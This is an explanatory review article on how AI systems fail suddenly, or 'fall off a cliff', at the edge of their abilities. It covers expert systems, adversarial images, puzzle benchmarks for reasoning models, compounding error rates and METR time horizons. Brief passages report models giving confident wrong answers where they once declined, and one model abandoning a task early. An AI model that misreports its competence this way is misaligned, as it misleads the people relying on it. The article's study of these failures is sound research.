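# Performance precipices in AI systems: how gaps in ability turn from minor errors into dangerous failures

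## What a performance precipice is

A performance precipice is a point at which a small change in the task or conditions makes an AI system that has been working well suddenly work badly. Engineers more often call such a system "brittle", or talk about performance falling off a cliff. The harm depends on who acts on the system's mistake, how soon, and whether anyone can undo the result. If a dictation program turns "fifteen" into "fifty" in a private note about how many chairs to put out, the writer can spot the mistake and fix it. In a medical order for milligrams of a sedative, the same mistake more than triples the dose. A test that counts wrong words would score both mistakes the same.

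*Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) uses speech recognition as an example. A program may understand a sentence spoken by a New Yorker but fail on the same sentence spoken by someone from Appalachia. This kind of failure is frustrating in a phone menu, but in a car or a hospital it can kill someone.

A model is a trained program, a very large set of numbers that turns an input (a question, a photograph) into an output (an answer, a label). An agent is a model with tools that turn its outputs into actions, such as running commands, editing a database or moving money. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare models. An evaluation set is the set of inputs on which a developer tests a system before release. Deployment means putting the system to work for real users, who bring whatever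 inputs they have.

The opposite of a precipice is graceful degradation, in which performance declines gradually as conditions worsen. *Distributed Computing From First Principles* (2025) applies the term to networks of computers, where, as more machines fail, a well-designed service drops functions in a controlled way and keeps the critical ones running. *A resilience glossary shaped by context* (2023), a review of terms for critical infrastructure, describes a brittle system as one that suddenly collapses when disruptions push it past a threshold. Computer scientists were calling programs brittle by the early 1980s, so the glossary's attribution of the term to the resilience researcher David Woods in 2015 can only be right for infrastructure.

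A capability gap is a task or condition that a system handles badly even though it does well on tasks that look similar or harder. A performance precipice is the edge of a gap where performance drops suddenly. At the edge of some gaps, performance declines gradually instead, which gives the user some warning. A system with many gaps alongside its strengths has uneven capability, often called "jagged".

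### Two curves

The standard picture of a precipice comes from work on communications networks. *Brittle System Analysis* (Bush, Hershey and Vosburgh, 1999) compares two curves that plot a system's performance against an operating condition, such as network load. The high-performing system stays near the top until conditions exceed what its designers allowed for, and then its performance drops almost straight down. The weaker system performs worse across the whole normal range but declines only gradually past the limit. If the first system's drop is deep enough, the curves cross, and the weaker system performs better from there on.

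Bush and colleagues borrow their terms from materials science. Hardness is the level of performance inside the tolerated range, ductility is the level outside it, and brittleness is hardness divided by ductility. Designers, they complain, tune for hardness and rarely look at what happens once a system leaves its range. Their formula for the value of a system includes both:

utility = P(inside) × H × U(normal) + P(outside) × D × U(outside)

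Here P is the probability that conditions fall inside or outside the range, H is hardness, D is ductility, and each U is what performance is worth to the user in that situation.

Suppose the brittle system has a hardness of 0.95 and a ductility of 0.20, while the gentler one has 0.85 and 0.70. If performance matters equally everywhere, the brittle system is the better choice as long as conditions leave the range less than one time in six. If performance outside the range matters ten times as much, because emergencies happen there, the break-even point falls to about one time in fifty. A precipice may therefore be a reasonable trade-off for better performance in ordinary conditions, but only if someone has estimated how often conditions leave the range and how much harm results.

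The curves are drawings, so they don't prove that stronger systems must fall more steeply. The argument for a trade-off rests on an analogy (impurities make a metal harder but more brittle) and some network examples. One of the network examples is convincing. A network that holds bandwidth in reserve cuts off fewer calls in progress, but it serves fewer users because they can't use the reserved bandwidth. The paper doesn't show that a trained AI model faces a similar trade-off.

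Computer networks also show how a precipice can stay hidden. As traffic through a router rises, the router needs more processing power to keep forwarding every packet of data. Deliveries continue normally while its queue fills, but once the queue is full, the router starts dropping packets. An operator can see the problem coming by monitoring the queue, but gets very little warning from monitoring deliveries alone.

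### From expert systems to neural networks

In AI, the complaint goes back to expert systems, programs popular in the 1980s that stored a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. MYCIN, one of the best known, advised physicians on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) reports that, within its intended use, MYCIN scored better than medical students, interns and practicing physicians, and as well as experts in bacterial disease. But if a user entered cholera bacteria in the patient's intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before that. MYCIN's rules covered bacteria, symptoms, tests and drugs, but the program had no representation of illness or death.

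When MYCIN was given a bacterium missing from its database, such as the one that causes Legionnaires' disease, it printed "unrecognized response" and stopped. Both this case and the previous one lie beyond MYCIN's competence, but the physician gets an error message only in this one. McCarthy uses "brittle" to mean that such programs are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually have no way to detect when they have reached their limits. McCarthy also notes that a physician would presumably know to treat the diarrhea, so a competent user would still have saved the patient despite MYCIN's fatally incomplete advice.

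Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, named brittleness in the face of unforeseen problems and the labor involved as the two major limitations in building large software. Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, described brittleness with an image that has stuck. Expert systems work on a "high plateau" of competence until they reach the end of their knowledge, and "then they fall off precipitously". People fall too, but from a much broader plateau and more gently.

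Lenat and Feigenbaum's explanation is that people can fall back on more general knowledge. An engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can try general electronics, then everyday ideas about leaks and breaks, and finally switching the device off and on or hitting it. Each layer of knowledge is weaker than the one above it but applies to more problems. An expert system had only the top layer. They estimated that 50 to 1,000 rules were enough for competence at many useful tasks, so builders could reach that level without adding the more general layers. In their invented example, a program for skin diseases might conclude that a ten-year-old car with reddish spots had measles. The CYC project attempted to supply the missing layers by entering a huge stock of general knowledge over a decade.

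Neural networks seemed to offer another way to avoid performance precipices. They learn numerical connection strengths from examples instead of following written rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* entry, one of their attractions is graceful degradation, meaning that noisy input or the loss of some units makes a network's response somewhat less accurate, whereas similar damage to a conventional computer typically causes complete failure.

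In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues made a deep network misclassify an image by changing it in a way a person can hardly see. The same change also fooled a different network trained on a different subset of the data, so the flaw was not an accident of one training run. The researchers concluded that the mapping from input to output is "fairly discontinuous".

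These two findings can both be true. Random noise pushes a network's output in many directions at once, and the pushes tend to cancel out. Szegedy and colleagues instead searched for the change that raised the network's error the most. A network's performance can decline gradually for nearly every direction of change in the input and still drop sharply for a few. Their search can't measure how often ordinary photographs lead to these sharp drops.

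Ordinary conditions can produce performance precipices. Cummings describes driverless-car vision that fails when snow partly covers the lane markings or a branch hides part of a traffic sign. Engineers usually respond by collecting more examples of those conditions. Cummings doubts that this can continue indefinitely, because every new sensor, and every new set of conditions it encounters, requires more data.

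In *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, Brachman and Levesque (2021) define brittleness as the failure to produce reasonable outcomes just beyond the boundaries of a system's expertise, and they hold that it applies "equally well" to systems trained on large amounts of data. They also think Lenat's remedy was incomplete, because a system can have millions of commonsense facts and still not apply the right one when something odd happens. Their evidence was a collection of blunders by image classifiers, self-driving cars and early GPT language models, which shows that the problem existed but not how common it was. Today's language models have far more general knowledge than those systems did. We have to measure whether they fail more gradually at the limits of their ability, and so far tests still find steep collapses in performance.

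### Counting the harm

To get from errors to harm takes some arithmetic. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use a classical definition of risk from safety engineering: the probability that a system breaks a constraint, multiplied by the expected severity when it does. Applying this to failures in general and multiplying by the amount of use gives a total:

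expected harm = number of uses × failure rate × average severity

The failure rate is the share of uses in which the system fails. Severity is how much harm one failure does. If the dictation program gets one word wrong in every thousand uses, a million uses produce a thousand errors. If these are private notes and each correction takes a minute, people spend about 17 hours fixing them. If they are medical orders, and only one error in a hundred slips past the staff and injures someone, ten patients are injured. The number of uses and the failure rate are the same in both cases, and only the severity differs.

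The average severity must be taken over failures, not all uses. Suppose that 90 of 100 uses are routine, with a 1% failure rate and a harm of 1 per failure, and the other 10 are difficult, with a 20% failure rate and a harm of 100 per failure. The expected harm is 0.9 × 1 plus 2 × 100, or about 201. An analyst who multiplies the 2.9 expected failures by the average stakes of all 100 uses gets about 32, less than a sixth of the true figure, because this method ignores that failures are more common in the uses where they do the most harm.

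A benchmark average conceals how severe a system's failures are and how often it would fail on a different mix of tasks. Every miss counts the same, so, as Rabanser and colleagues point out, accuracy can't distinguish a harmless formatting error from a deleted file. And a score of 95% means a failure rate of 5% only on the benchmark's own mix of tasks. One system might fail 5% of the time on every kind of task. Another might fail 1% of the time on ordinary tasks and 80% of the time on an unusual kind that makes up a twentieth of the test. Both score about 95%. In a workplace where half the tasks are of the unusual kind, the first would still succeed 95% of the time, but the second only about 60%.

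Something like this happened to an experimental US Air Force target-recognition program. According to the news report *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program did well under perfect conditions, but a subtle change cut its success rate to about 25%.

Rabanser and colleagues respond by scoring agents on reliability separately from accuracy. Their measure of reliability covers whether an agent behaves the same way on repeated runs, whether it holds up when conditions change, and whether its stated confidence matches its results. They also score safety, but leave it out of the overall average because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a high average score. The average would hide its tail risk, the risk from the rare inputs on which a system behaves worst. Their severity scale is rather compressed,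 however. It gives a low-severity violation a weight of 0.25 and a high-severity one a weight of 1, so the worst outcome counts only four times as much as the mildest, although a fatal dose is far more than four times as bad as a misspelled note.

### Sharpness, location and cost

People who argue about brittle AI tend to conflate how sharply performance drops, where it drops, and how much harm the drop causes. A system can do badly on any one of these and well on the other two.

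Sharpness is the easiest to test. Rabanser and colleagues divide an agent's accuracy under slightly altered conditions by its accuracy under normal ones. For example, a database might return its fields in a different order, or a customer might write "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". If a change like that halves the accuracy, the agent has a precipice. The ratio compares only two points, so it doesn't show where between them the accuracy drops.

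How often a system fails this way depends on where the precipice lies. Brachman and Levesque concede that brittleness may not matter much in a program that only plays chess, because its whole world is the board and the pieces. A self-driving car operates in a world without such limits. Knowing where the precipice lies also helps a great deal, because an operator can keep the system away from a known weakness or hand those cases to a person. MYCIN's blind spot for cholera, for example, was dangerous mainly when the physician using it didn't know about it.

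How serious a failure is depends heavily on whether the damage lasts. Bush and colleagues distinguish degradation that a system can recover from, which they call reversible strain, from degradation that it can't. A model that gives a garbled answer to a bad input may answer the next one well, but if an agent deletes a company's only copy of its records, better inputs won't restore them. Gradual degradation can also cause serious harm. If a dosing program drifts a little further from the right answer each month, no sudden failure alerts anyone, and many patients may get the wrong dose before somebody checks.

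## How sharply performance falls as tasks get harder

Researchers look for precipices by making one kind of task gradually harder. They add a disk to a puzzle or a link to a chain of reasoning, keep the rules the same, and plot the success rate at each level of difficulty. Most recent tests of this kind use reasoning models, which are language models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Language models produce text in tokens, pieces about the length of a short word, and every model has a limit on how many tokens it can write in one response.

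### Apple's puzzles

The best-known test comes from *The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 Apple paper by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues. The researchers used four puzzles whose size they could set exactly. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. The researchers analyzed 25 attempts per model at each size, and a simulator checked every move.

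Claude 3.7 Sonnet was close to perfect on the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves. At eight disks, which takes 255, the models began to fail, and nearly all the solutions Claude tried in its reasoning were wrong. On the other puzzles, too, accuracy slipped at first as the puzzles grew, then dropped to about zero at a size that varied by model. Reasoning models could handle larger puzzles than the same models without the extra reasoning, but the accuracy of both eventually fell to about zero.

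The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles got larger, until accuracy was about to collapse. Then they wrote less, although they mostly had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues also put the solution method in the prompt, so the models only had to follow it. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size, which suggests that the models had trouble carrying out a long procedure.

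In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat, and a rule limits who may be left with whom. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves to solve. A model can therefore make more than 100 correct moves in one puzzle but fail at the fifth move of another. The researchers suspect this is because the web has fewer worked examples of River Crossing.

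### Objections to the puzzles

Lawsen (2025) replied to the paper the same month in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointing out that some of the River Crossing puzzles have no solution. Six or more pairs can't get across in a boat that holds three people, yet the grading program marked every model wrong for not doing it. This mistake invalidates the results for six or more pairs, but it doesn't explain the failures at three pairs, because that puzzle can be solved.

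Lawsen's other objection, that the models ran short of space to write their answers, is weaker than it first looked. At about ten tokens per move, eight disks need around 2,550 tokens, and the models had up to 64,000. By Lawsen's own estimate, the limit would only start to matter at 12 or 13 disks. An early draft put it at about seven, which would have matched the collapse, but it wrongly assumed that models write out the whole list of moves again at every step. Lawsen's alternative explanation is that the models stopped early by themselves. One replication found an output that broke off with the explanation that it was stopping "to avoid making this too long".

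Lawsen also asked several models for a short computer program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen admits to running too few trials for proper statistics. Writing out the moves would have taken more than 300,000 tokens. The programs show that the models could state the method, but not that they could carry it out themselves for 255 moves, which is what Apple had tested. That difference may not matter to a user who can run the program.

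In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (July 2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues tested the space objection by having Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time. Each new request started from where the last one ended, so no single answer was long. The model still struggled at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and began to struggle at four disks. In most trials, the pair made only legal moves but went back and forth without finishing.

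In a repeat of River Crossing that used only solvable puzzles, Gemini reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat that holds four, which takes up to 200 moves. Its worst results came with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three. Those versions have very few solutions, so a mistake is hard to avoid. Someone who tested only the small boats and extended the curve would have predicted that Gemini would fail with 100 pairs.

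The objections invalidate most of the River Crossing result, but not the collapse in performance on Tower of Hanoi. Whether performance also collapses outside a few famous puzzles is a separate question.

### Longer chains and bigger grids

Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues wanted a task where the answer stays fairly short as the problem gets harder. In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (October 2025), they tested whether models could find a route from one numbered point to another, given a list of one-way links between points. They measured difficulty by "lookahead", roughly the number of rounds of searching needed before the right first step is certain.

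On an older benchmark of this kind, o3-mini scored 99% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 96%, but the problems had an average lookahead below two. The new problems had lookaheads from 2 to 800. As lookahead increased, accuracy held up at first and then dropped abruptly to zero. Most of the drop came at lookaheads of around 100 to 200, and it came sooner when the starting point had more branches. OpenAI's larger o3 model, which the researchers could afford to run only at lookaheads of 300 and 512, scored 10% with two branches and zero with more.

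The researchers checked why each answer had ended and found that the reasoning models had rarely hit a token limit, so token limits didn't cause the drop in accuracy. They also tested networks that were a single chain with no branches, where the model only had to keep finding the next link in the list. Accuracy still fell when the chain was long. But when the researchers listed the links in the order of the route, every model was nearly perfect.

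They then read DeepSeek-R1's working in 20 cases where it had wrongly reported that no route existed. In 15 of them it missed a link that was in the list, and in 5 it overlooked one of the branches at the start. After that one oversight, it usually searched the wrong branch correctly and concluded that there was no route.

The researchers also turned the networks into logic problems made of sentences like "if someone is a cat, then they are a mammal" and asked only for the next step of the proof. Accuracy collapsed earlier on these problems, at lookaheads between 10 and 64. It settled at about one half with two branches and one quarter with four, the same as guessing.

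How much this matters depends on how often real problems are that deep. Rameshkumar and colleagues measured this in several large datasets. In one big network of facts, a lookahead of 100 is at the 99th percentile, so nearly all questions about it fall below the depth where performance drops sharply. In a collection of mathematical proofs, the median length is 16 lines and the 75th percentile is 32. If we treat a line of proof as roughly one step of lookahead, about half of those proofs are in or beyond the range where next-step accuracy was collapsing.

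Other tests cover more tasks but give less detail about how suddenly performance falls. *Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, May 2025) presents more than 100 programs that generate problems at adjustable difficulty, and reports a "difficulty cliff" between the easy and hard settings. From easy to hard, o3-mini's accuracy fell by 71.9% on code, 33.8% on graphs and 25.6% on algorithms, and DeepSeek-R1's fell by 61.8%, 29.6% and 27.9%. Two settings are too few to tell whether accuracy fell suddenly or gradually as difficulty increased.

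*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested 101 models on 44 kinds of generated problem. Models that solved 80–90% of Sudoku puzzles on a 4×4 grid solved fewer than 10% on the usual 9×9 grid. Most models with downloadable weights could solve the Tower of Hanoi with three to five disks but failed completely with six or more. The study excluded any problem whose solution wouldn't fit within a model's token limit, which addresses Lawsen's complaint. However, the Sudoku comparison has the same weakness as the one in Reasoning Gym. A 4×4 grid has 16 cells and a 9×9 grid has 81, so performance could have declined gradually between those sizes.

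### How small errors add up

A model can produce a curve that looks like a collapse without getting any worse at anything. Suppose it gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, and a single wrong step ruins the whole task. If the steps are independent of each other, then:

chance of success over n steps = pⁿ

where p is the chance of getting one step right. With p = 0.99, the model succeeds 90% of the time over 10 steps, 37% over 100 and 5% over 300. It's just as accurate on step 300 as on step 1. Someone who had only used it for short tasks would still find that it had become nearly useless.

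The Tower of Hanoi makes this look even more abrupt, because the charts count disks, and each extra disk doubles the number of moves. Here is what the formula gives for two levels of accuracy per move:

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 93% | 99% |
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 0% | 36% |
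| 12 | 4,095 | about 0% | 2% |

Cutting the error rate to a tenth moves the drop by a little over three disks but doesn't make it any gentler. This is one reason a precipice can persist through several generations of better models.

Compounding partly explains Apple's results. If "near-perfect" with five disks means a 95% success rate over 31 moves, the same error rate per move would give about 66% over the 255 moves needed for eight disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet seems to have done much worse than that with eight disks, since nearly all the solutions in its working were wrong. With a constant error rate, the first mistake should also come equally early on average with 10 disks as with 12. But Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks and went wrong before move 50 with 12. So the model seems to have made more mistakes per move on the larger puzzles,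 in addition to the compounding.

The formula assumes that steps are independent, which often won't be true. Suppose a model gets 99.9% of steps right in half its runs and 98.1% in the other half. Its average is still 99%, but it completes a 300-step task 37% of the time, not 5%, because the better runs usually make it to the end. Correlated errors like these make success fall more gradually as tasks get longer. If a model instead gets less accurate as its own working accumulates, success falls faster than the formula predicts.

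The ability to recover from mistakes affects completion rates more than anything else. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and catches and repairs a fraction r of its mistakes, its effective error rate per step is (1 − p) × (1 − r). At 99% accuracy per step, a model that repairs half its mistakes finishes a 300-step task 22% of the time, while one that repairs 90% finishes 74% of the time. Lawsen similarly objects that applying the formula to language models assumes they can't notice their limits and adapt.

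The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning models actually correct their own mistakes. Srivastava and colleagues found that in a 127-move Tower of Hanoi, reasoning models got to move 89 before going wrong, compared with move 23 for ordinary models. But they also found that attempts at self-correction introduced errors 87.6% of the time. When DeepSeek-R1 missed links, nothing about the wrong branch looked wrong, so the model had no cue to go back. Recovery is much easier when there is an external sign of the mistake, such as a program crash or a failed test.

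### Gradual declines

On some tests, performance declines without collapsing. In the personal relation task, a model reads a description of six people and who is whose friend, enemy, parent or child, then works out who a phrase such as "Amber's parent's friend" refers to. Evelo, Fowlie and Paperno (2026) tested five models on this task in *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength*. They define complexity as the number of relations in the phrase plus one. Average accuracy fell from 93.0% at complexity 3 to 88.2% at 4, 86.0% at 5 and 82.4% at 6. GPT-4.1 lost about five points over that range, while Llama 3.3 lost nearly 20.

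Compounding predicts almost exactly these scores, even though they look like graceful degradation. Complexity 3 means two relations. If 93.0% is the success rate over two steps, the formula gives 89.7% for three, 86.5% for four and 83.4% for five, all within about 1.5 percentage points of the real scores. The averages mix several models and versions of the task, so the fit may be partly luck. The test stops at five relations, where a compounding curve is still fairly flat, so it can't show whether performance would hold up on phrases with many more relations. At the same rate, a model would get a phrase with 20 relations right a little under half the time.

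Srivastava and colleagues found gradual declines as well as collapses. Accuracy on arithmetic and sorting fell roughly in a straight line as the problems grew. In graph coloring, a model has to color the points of a network so that no two linked points match. The accuracy of GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, fell from 100% on 12-point networks to 77% on 40-point networks. On cryptarithmetic, where letters stand for digits in a sum, its accuracy rose from 78.0% to 90.4% as the words got longer, so the larger problems were easier, as with Gemini's 100 pairs. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that larger problems of this kind may have more structure for a model to use.

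*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) is an older paper, but it most directly challenges the idea that AI is brittle. Lohn degraded 1,000 photographs in ten ways, such as blurring, darkening, adding noise or covering parts with blocks, at ten levels of severity each, and ran five standard image-recognition networks on them without retraining. Accuracy mostly declined gradually. With one kind of blur, it fell in roughly a straight line and then leveled off well above chance. Some of the other declines were more sudden, and a network that was accurate on noisy images might be inaccurate when the brightness changed.

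Lohn also looked at published results for Deep Speech 2, a speech-recognition system. It got 3.1% of words wrong on clearly read news text, 22.9% on Indian-accented English and 42.6% on one set of noisy recordings. People transcribing the same recordings got 5.0%, 22.2% and 31.3% wrong. The system's error rate rose more than people's did, but it did not fail completely. Lohn concludes that these systems don't fit the usual meaning of "brittle", because their performance declines gradually outside normal conditions and isn't reliable enough within them. An image classifier that is wrong more than once in 100 uses is far less reliable than certifiers of aircraft or car systems normally accept.

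The results of Lohn's tests and the puzzle tests can both be right, because they average over different things. If a single photograph is blurred more and more, the network's answer at some point flips suddenly from right to wrong. The flip comes much later for a large, sharp picture of a dog than for a small, distant one, so average accuracy over 1,000 pictures declines gradually. Every eight-disk Tower of Hanoi is basically the same puzzle, so a model tends to fail on all of them together. Average performance over a varied set of tasks can therefore decline smoothly even when it drops suddenly for individual users, each with their own kind of task.

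The choice of horizontal axis also affects how sharp a drop looks. When Lohn covered part of each photograph with one square block, accuracy fell slowly at first and then faster as the block grew. Lohn warns that this pattern may be misleading, because the chart plotted the length of the block's side, and the covered area grows with the square of that length. Plotting Tower of Hanoi results by the number of disks instead of moves has a stronger effect of the same kind, because each added disk roughly doubles the minimum number of moves.

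*Logical Phase Transitions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) reports that accuracy on logic problems stays level as complexity rises, then drops within one or more narrow bands. To measure complexity, the researchers add up logical symbols and reasoning steps, then transform the total with a formula they chose partly to fit the data better. The formula could account for some of the sharp drops and level stretches, because a curve looks steeper where its scale is squeezed and flatter where it is stretched. When the researchers sorted the problems into three broad groups, a 7-billion-parameter model that reasoned step by step scored 75.5%, 58.4% and 39.4%, which is a fairly even decline.

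### When the scoring makes the drop

Nearly all of these tests are all-or-nothing, so one illegal move fails the whole Tower of Hanoi and one wrong cell fails the whole Sudoku. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, 2023) argued that this kind of scoring can create sudden jumps in scores that don't reflect jumps in the model's ability. The paper was about abilities that seem to appear suddenly in larger models. GPT-3 models seemed to learn some kinds of arithmetic suddenly when the score required every digit to be right, but the same models improved smoothly with size when the researchers gave credit for partly right answers.

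The argument applies equally to harder tasks and larger models. In the table above, a model that gets 99% of moves right solves the eight-disk puzzle only 8% of the time. If the grader marked each move separately, the model would get about 252 of the 255 moves right and score 99%. A reader would think the model can't do the puzzle or that it has nearly mastered it, depending on which score they saw.

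Some collapses in performance remain even with more lenient scoring. In Rameshkumar and colleagues' proof test, the model had to name only the next step, so a single error could not spoil a long answer. Accuracy still fell to the level of guessing. Errors could have built up in the model's reasoning before it answered, but partial credit for the answer would not have prevented the drop.

Sometimes all-or-nothing scoring is right. If a program copies 300 invoices into a spreadsheet and gets three wrong, the other 297 are still useful, and 99% is a fair score. But if an agent makes a 300-step change to a live database, where each step builds on the one before, three wrong steps may leave the company with nothing that works. For that company the precipice is real, even if the model's accuracy per step never changed. Before calling a sudden drop an artifact, we have to consider how useful a partly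 right result is to the person who gets it.

### How wide the drop is

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how AI agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer, which describes the decline better than a single threshold does. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI agents try the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. Its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds four times out of five. The further apart the two horizons are, the more gradual the decline.

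In March 2025 METR reported that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons. A model that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person an hour would then succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take about 12 minutes. If models had a constant error rate per minute, the 80% horizon would be only about three times shorter (ln 0.5 / ln 0.8 ≈ 3.1). The decline on METR's tasks is therefore spread over a wider range of task lengths than a constant error rate would produce, probably because two tasks that both take a person an hour can differ greatly in difficulty for a model.

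A wide slope can still be a problem. People tend to quote the 50% horizon, but few jobs can tolerate failure half the time. Even with a constant error rate, a model would reach 99% success only on tasks about 69 times shorter than its 50% horizon. For the model with the one-hour horizon, those are tasks that take a person less than a minute.

### Newer models

A test from April 2026 suggests that as models improve, these collapses happen at higher levels of difficulty rather than disappearing. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) gave six models nine puzzles at rising levels of difficulty. The models included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, as well as the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Apple's test. GPT-5 Pro got about 80% of all the puzzles right and Gemini more than 70%. On Boolean satisfiability, a standard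 logic puzzle, GPT-5 Pro was still solving problems at level 6, while most of the others failed from level 3.

The stronger models' performance still fell sharply once the puzzles got hard enough. All six passed the first two levels of the Tower of Hanoi, but only Gemini and DeepSeek V3.2 passed level 4. On a puzzle about measuring water with two jugs, every model was perfect up to level 3, only Gemini passed level 4, and none passed level 5. On full 9×9 Sudoku grids, only GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking passed the easiest level, and no model passed a harder one. This agrees with the scores below 10% that Srivastava and colleagues found on 9×9 grids the year before.

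Average accuracy across all models and puzzles fell most steeply between levels 3 and 4. This is weaker evidence of a precipice than it sounds, because Utsho and colleagues define the collapse threshold as the point where accuracy drops fastest, and even a gentle decline has such a point. They also set the levels themselves and describe level 5 in advance as beyond what reasoning models can typically do. The results for single puzzles are more convincing, because a model often passes one level and fails the next. The stronger models also failed in different ways. GPT-5 Pro nearly always produced a complete answer, even when it was wrong. Nearly half of Kimi's attempts ended without a complete answer that the checking program could read, which is easier to catch than a complete but wrong answer.

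Training on harder problems helps somewhat. Zhang and colleagues retrained their 7-billion-parameter model on logic problems of gradually increasing complexity. With step-by-step reasoning, its score on the hardest group rose from 39.4% to 46.8%. Its score on the easiest group rose slightly more, from 75.5% to 84.0%, so performance still fell just as steeply from the easiest problems to the hardest.

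Giving a model tools may help more than making it larger. When Srivastava and colleagues took away the models' tools, overall accuracy fell by 16.81% for GPT-5 and by 43.95% for the much smaller GPT-5-nano. A model that can write and run a program doesn't have to keep track of 255 moves itself, and a program doesn't become more error-prone as the stack of disks grows. This only works for problems that someone can turn into a program, though. Rameshkumar and colleagues wrote their logic problems in ordinary sentences partly because such problems are harder to solve with code.

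## Why strong systems still fail at easy tasks

The hardest task an AI model has passed doesn't show where its ability ends, because the model may solve a differential equation and then add two four-digit numbers incorrectly. People usually judge what someone can do by the hardest thing they have seen that person do. This works for people because their skills tend to go together, so an engineer who can solve the equation can be expected to get the sum right.

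The word "jagged" for this unevenness goes back to a 2023 field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, describes "pockets" of high competence and "holes" of high error, and users can't easily tell which one their next question falls into.

How hard people find a question is only a weak guide to how hard AI models find it. *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (2026) compared people with models on questions about the physics of objects in videos. The correlation between human and model difficulty was 0.38, which means that human difficulty accounts for only about 14% of the variation in model difficulty. On the clips that people found hardest, the models scored 19.8 percentage points higher than people did. However, one of the models,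 V-JEPA2, was close to chance on those clips, so outscoring people on them doesn't show that a model is good at physics.

### The 2024 study of 32 models

The best-known study of the problem, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024), tested models that are now mostly outdated. It covered 32 models from 2020 to 2023: ten of OpenAI's GPT models, ten of Meta's LLaMA models and twelve BLOOM models from the BigScience project. Some were "raw" models, trained only to continue text. The others had extra training to follow instructions, often based on human feedback.

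The models had to add numbers of up to 100 digits, unscramble anagrams, name the largest city within a given distance of another, answer multiple-choice science questions, and rework information, such as by extracting the domain from an email address. The researchers asked each question in 15 natural phrasings and collected about 4.2 million answers. For each task, they found a measure of difficulty that matched people's expectations, such as the number of carries in a sum, and converted it into the percentage of people expected to fail.

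Within each task, how hard a question was for humans predicted the models' errors quite well. But the models also failed on easy questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% on the simplest ones, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on medium and hard ones. GPT-4 came closest to having a reliable range on science questions, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

Zhou and colleagues also separated wrong answers from "avoidant" ones, in which a model declined, dodged the question or produced text that wasn't an answer. The early GPT models avoided many questions. By GPT-4, avoidance had almost disappeared, and plausible wrong answers had replaced much of it. Models also didn't avoid hard questions more often than easy ones. Users therefore couldn't rely on a model to get even the easiest questions right or to decline even the hardest. People checking the answers often accepted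 wrong ones, which made this worse.

The "less reliable" in the title needs some qualification. The newer models answered more questions correctly, and changes in phrasing affected them less. Much of the raw models' avoidance was not really caution, but text that nobody could interpret as an answer. Still, users can immediately recognize gibberish as useless, but they can't tell when a model confidently names the wrong city.

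The study left out reasoning models and models that use tools. In a follow-up document, Zhou and colleagues tried a few newer models, including OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview. It unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". The researchers picked these examples by hand, so they show that such failures still happened but not how often.

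### Retests on newer models

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) still listed counting objects in an image, reasoning about physical space and recovering from basic errors among the weaknesses of leading systems. The most informative test since then is *Humanity's First Exam*, a benchmark built by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind. It has 136 sets of four questions, 544 in total, and each set tests the same skill with small changes, such as different names or a different layout. In one question, the system must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them.

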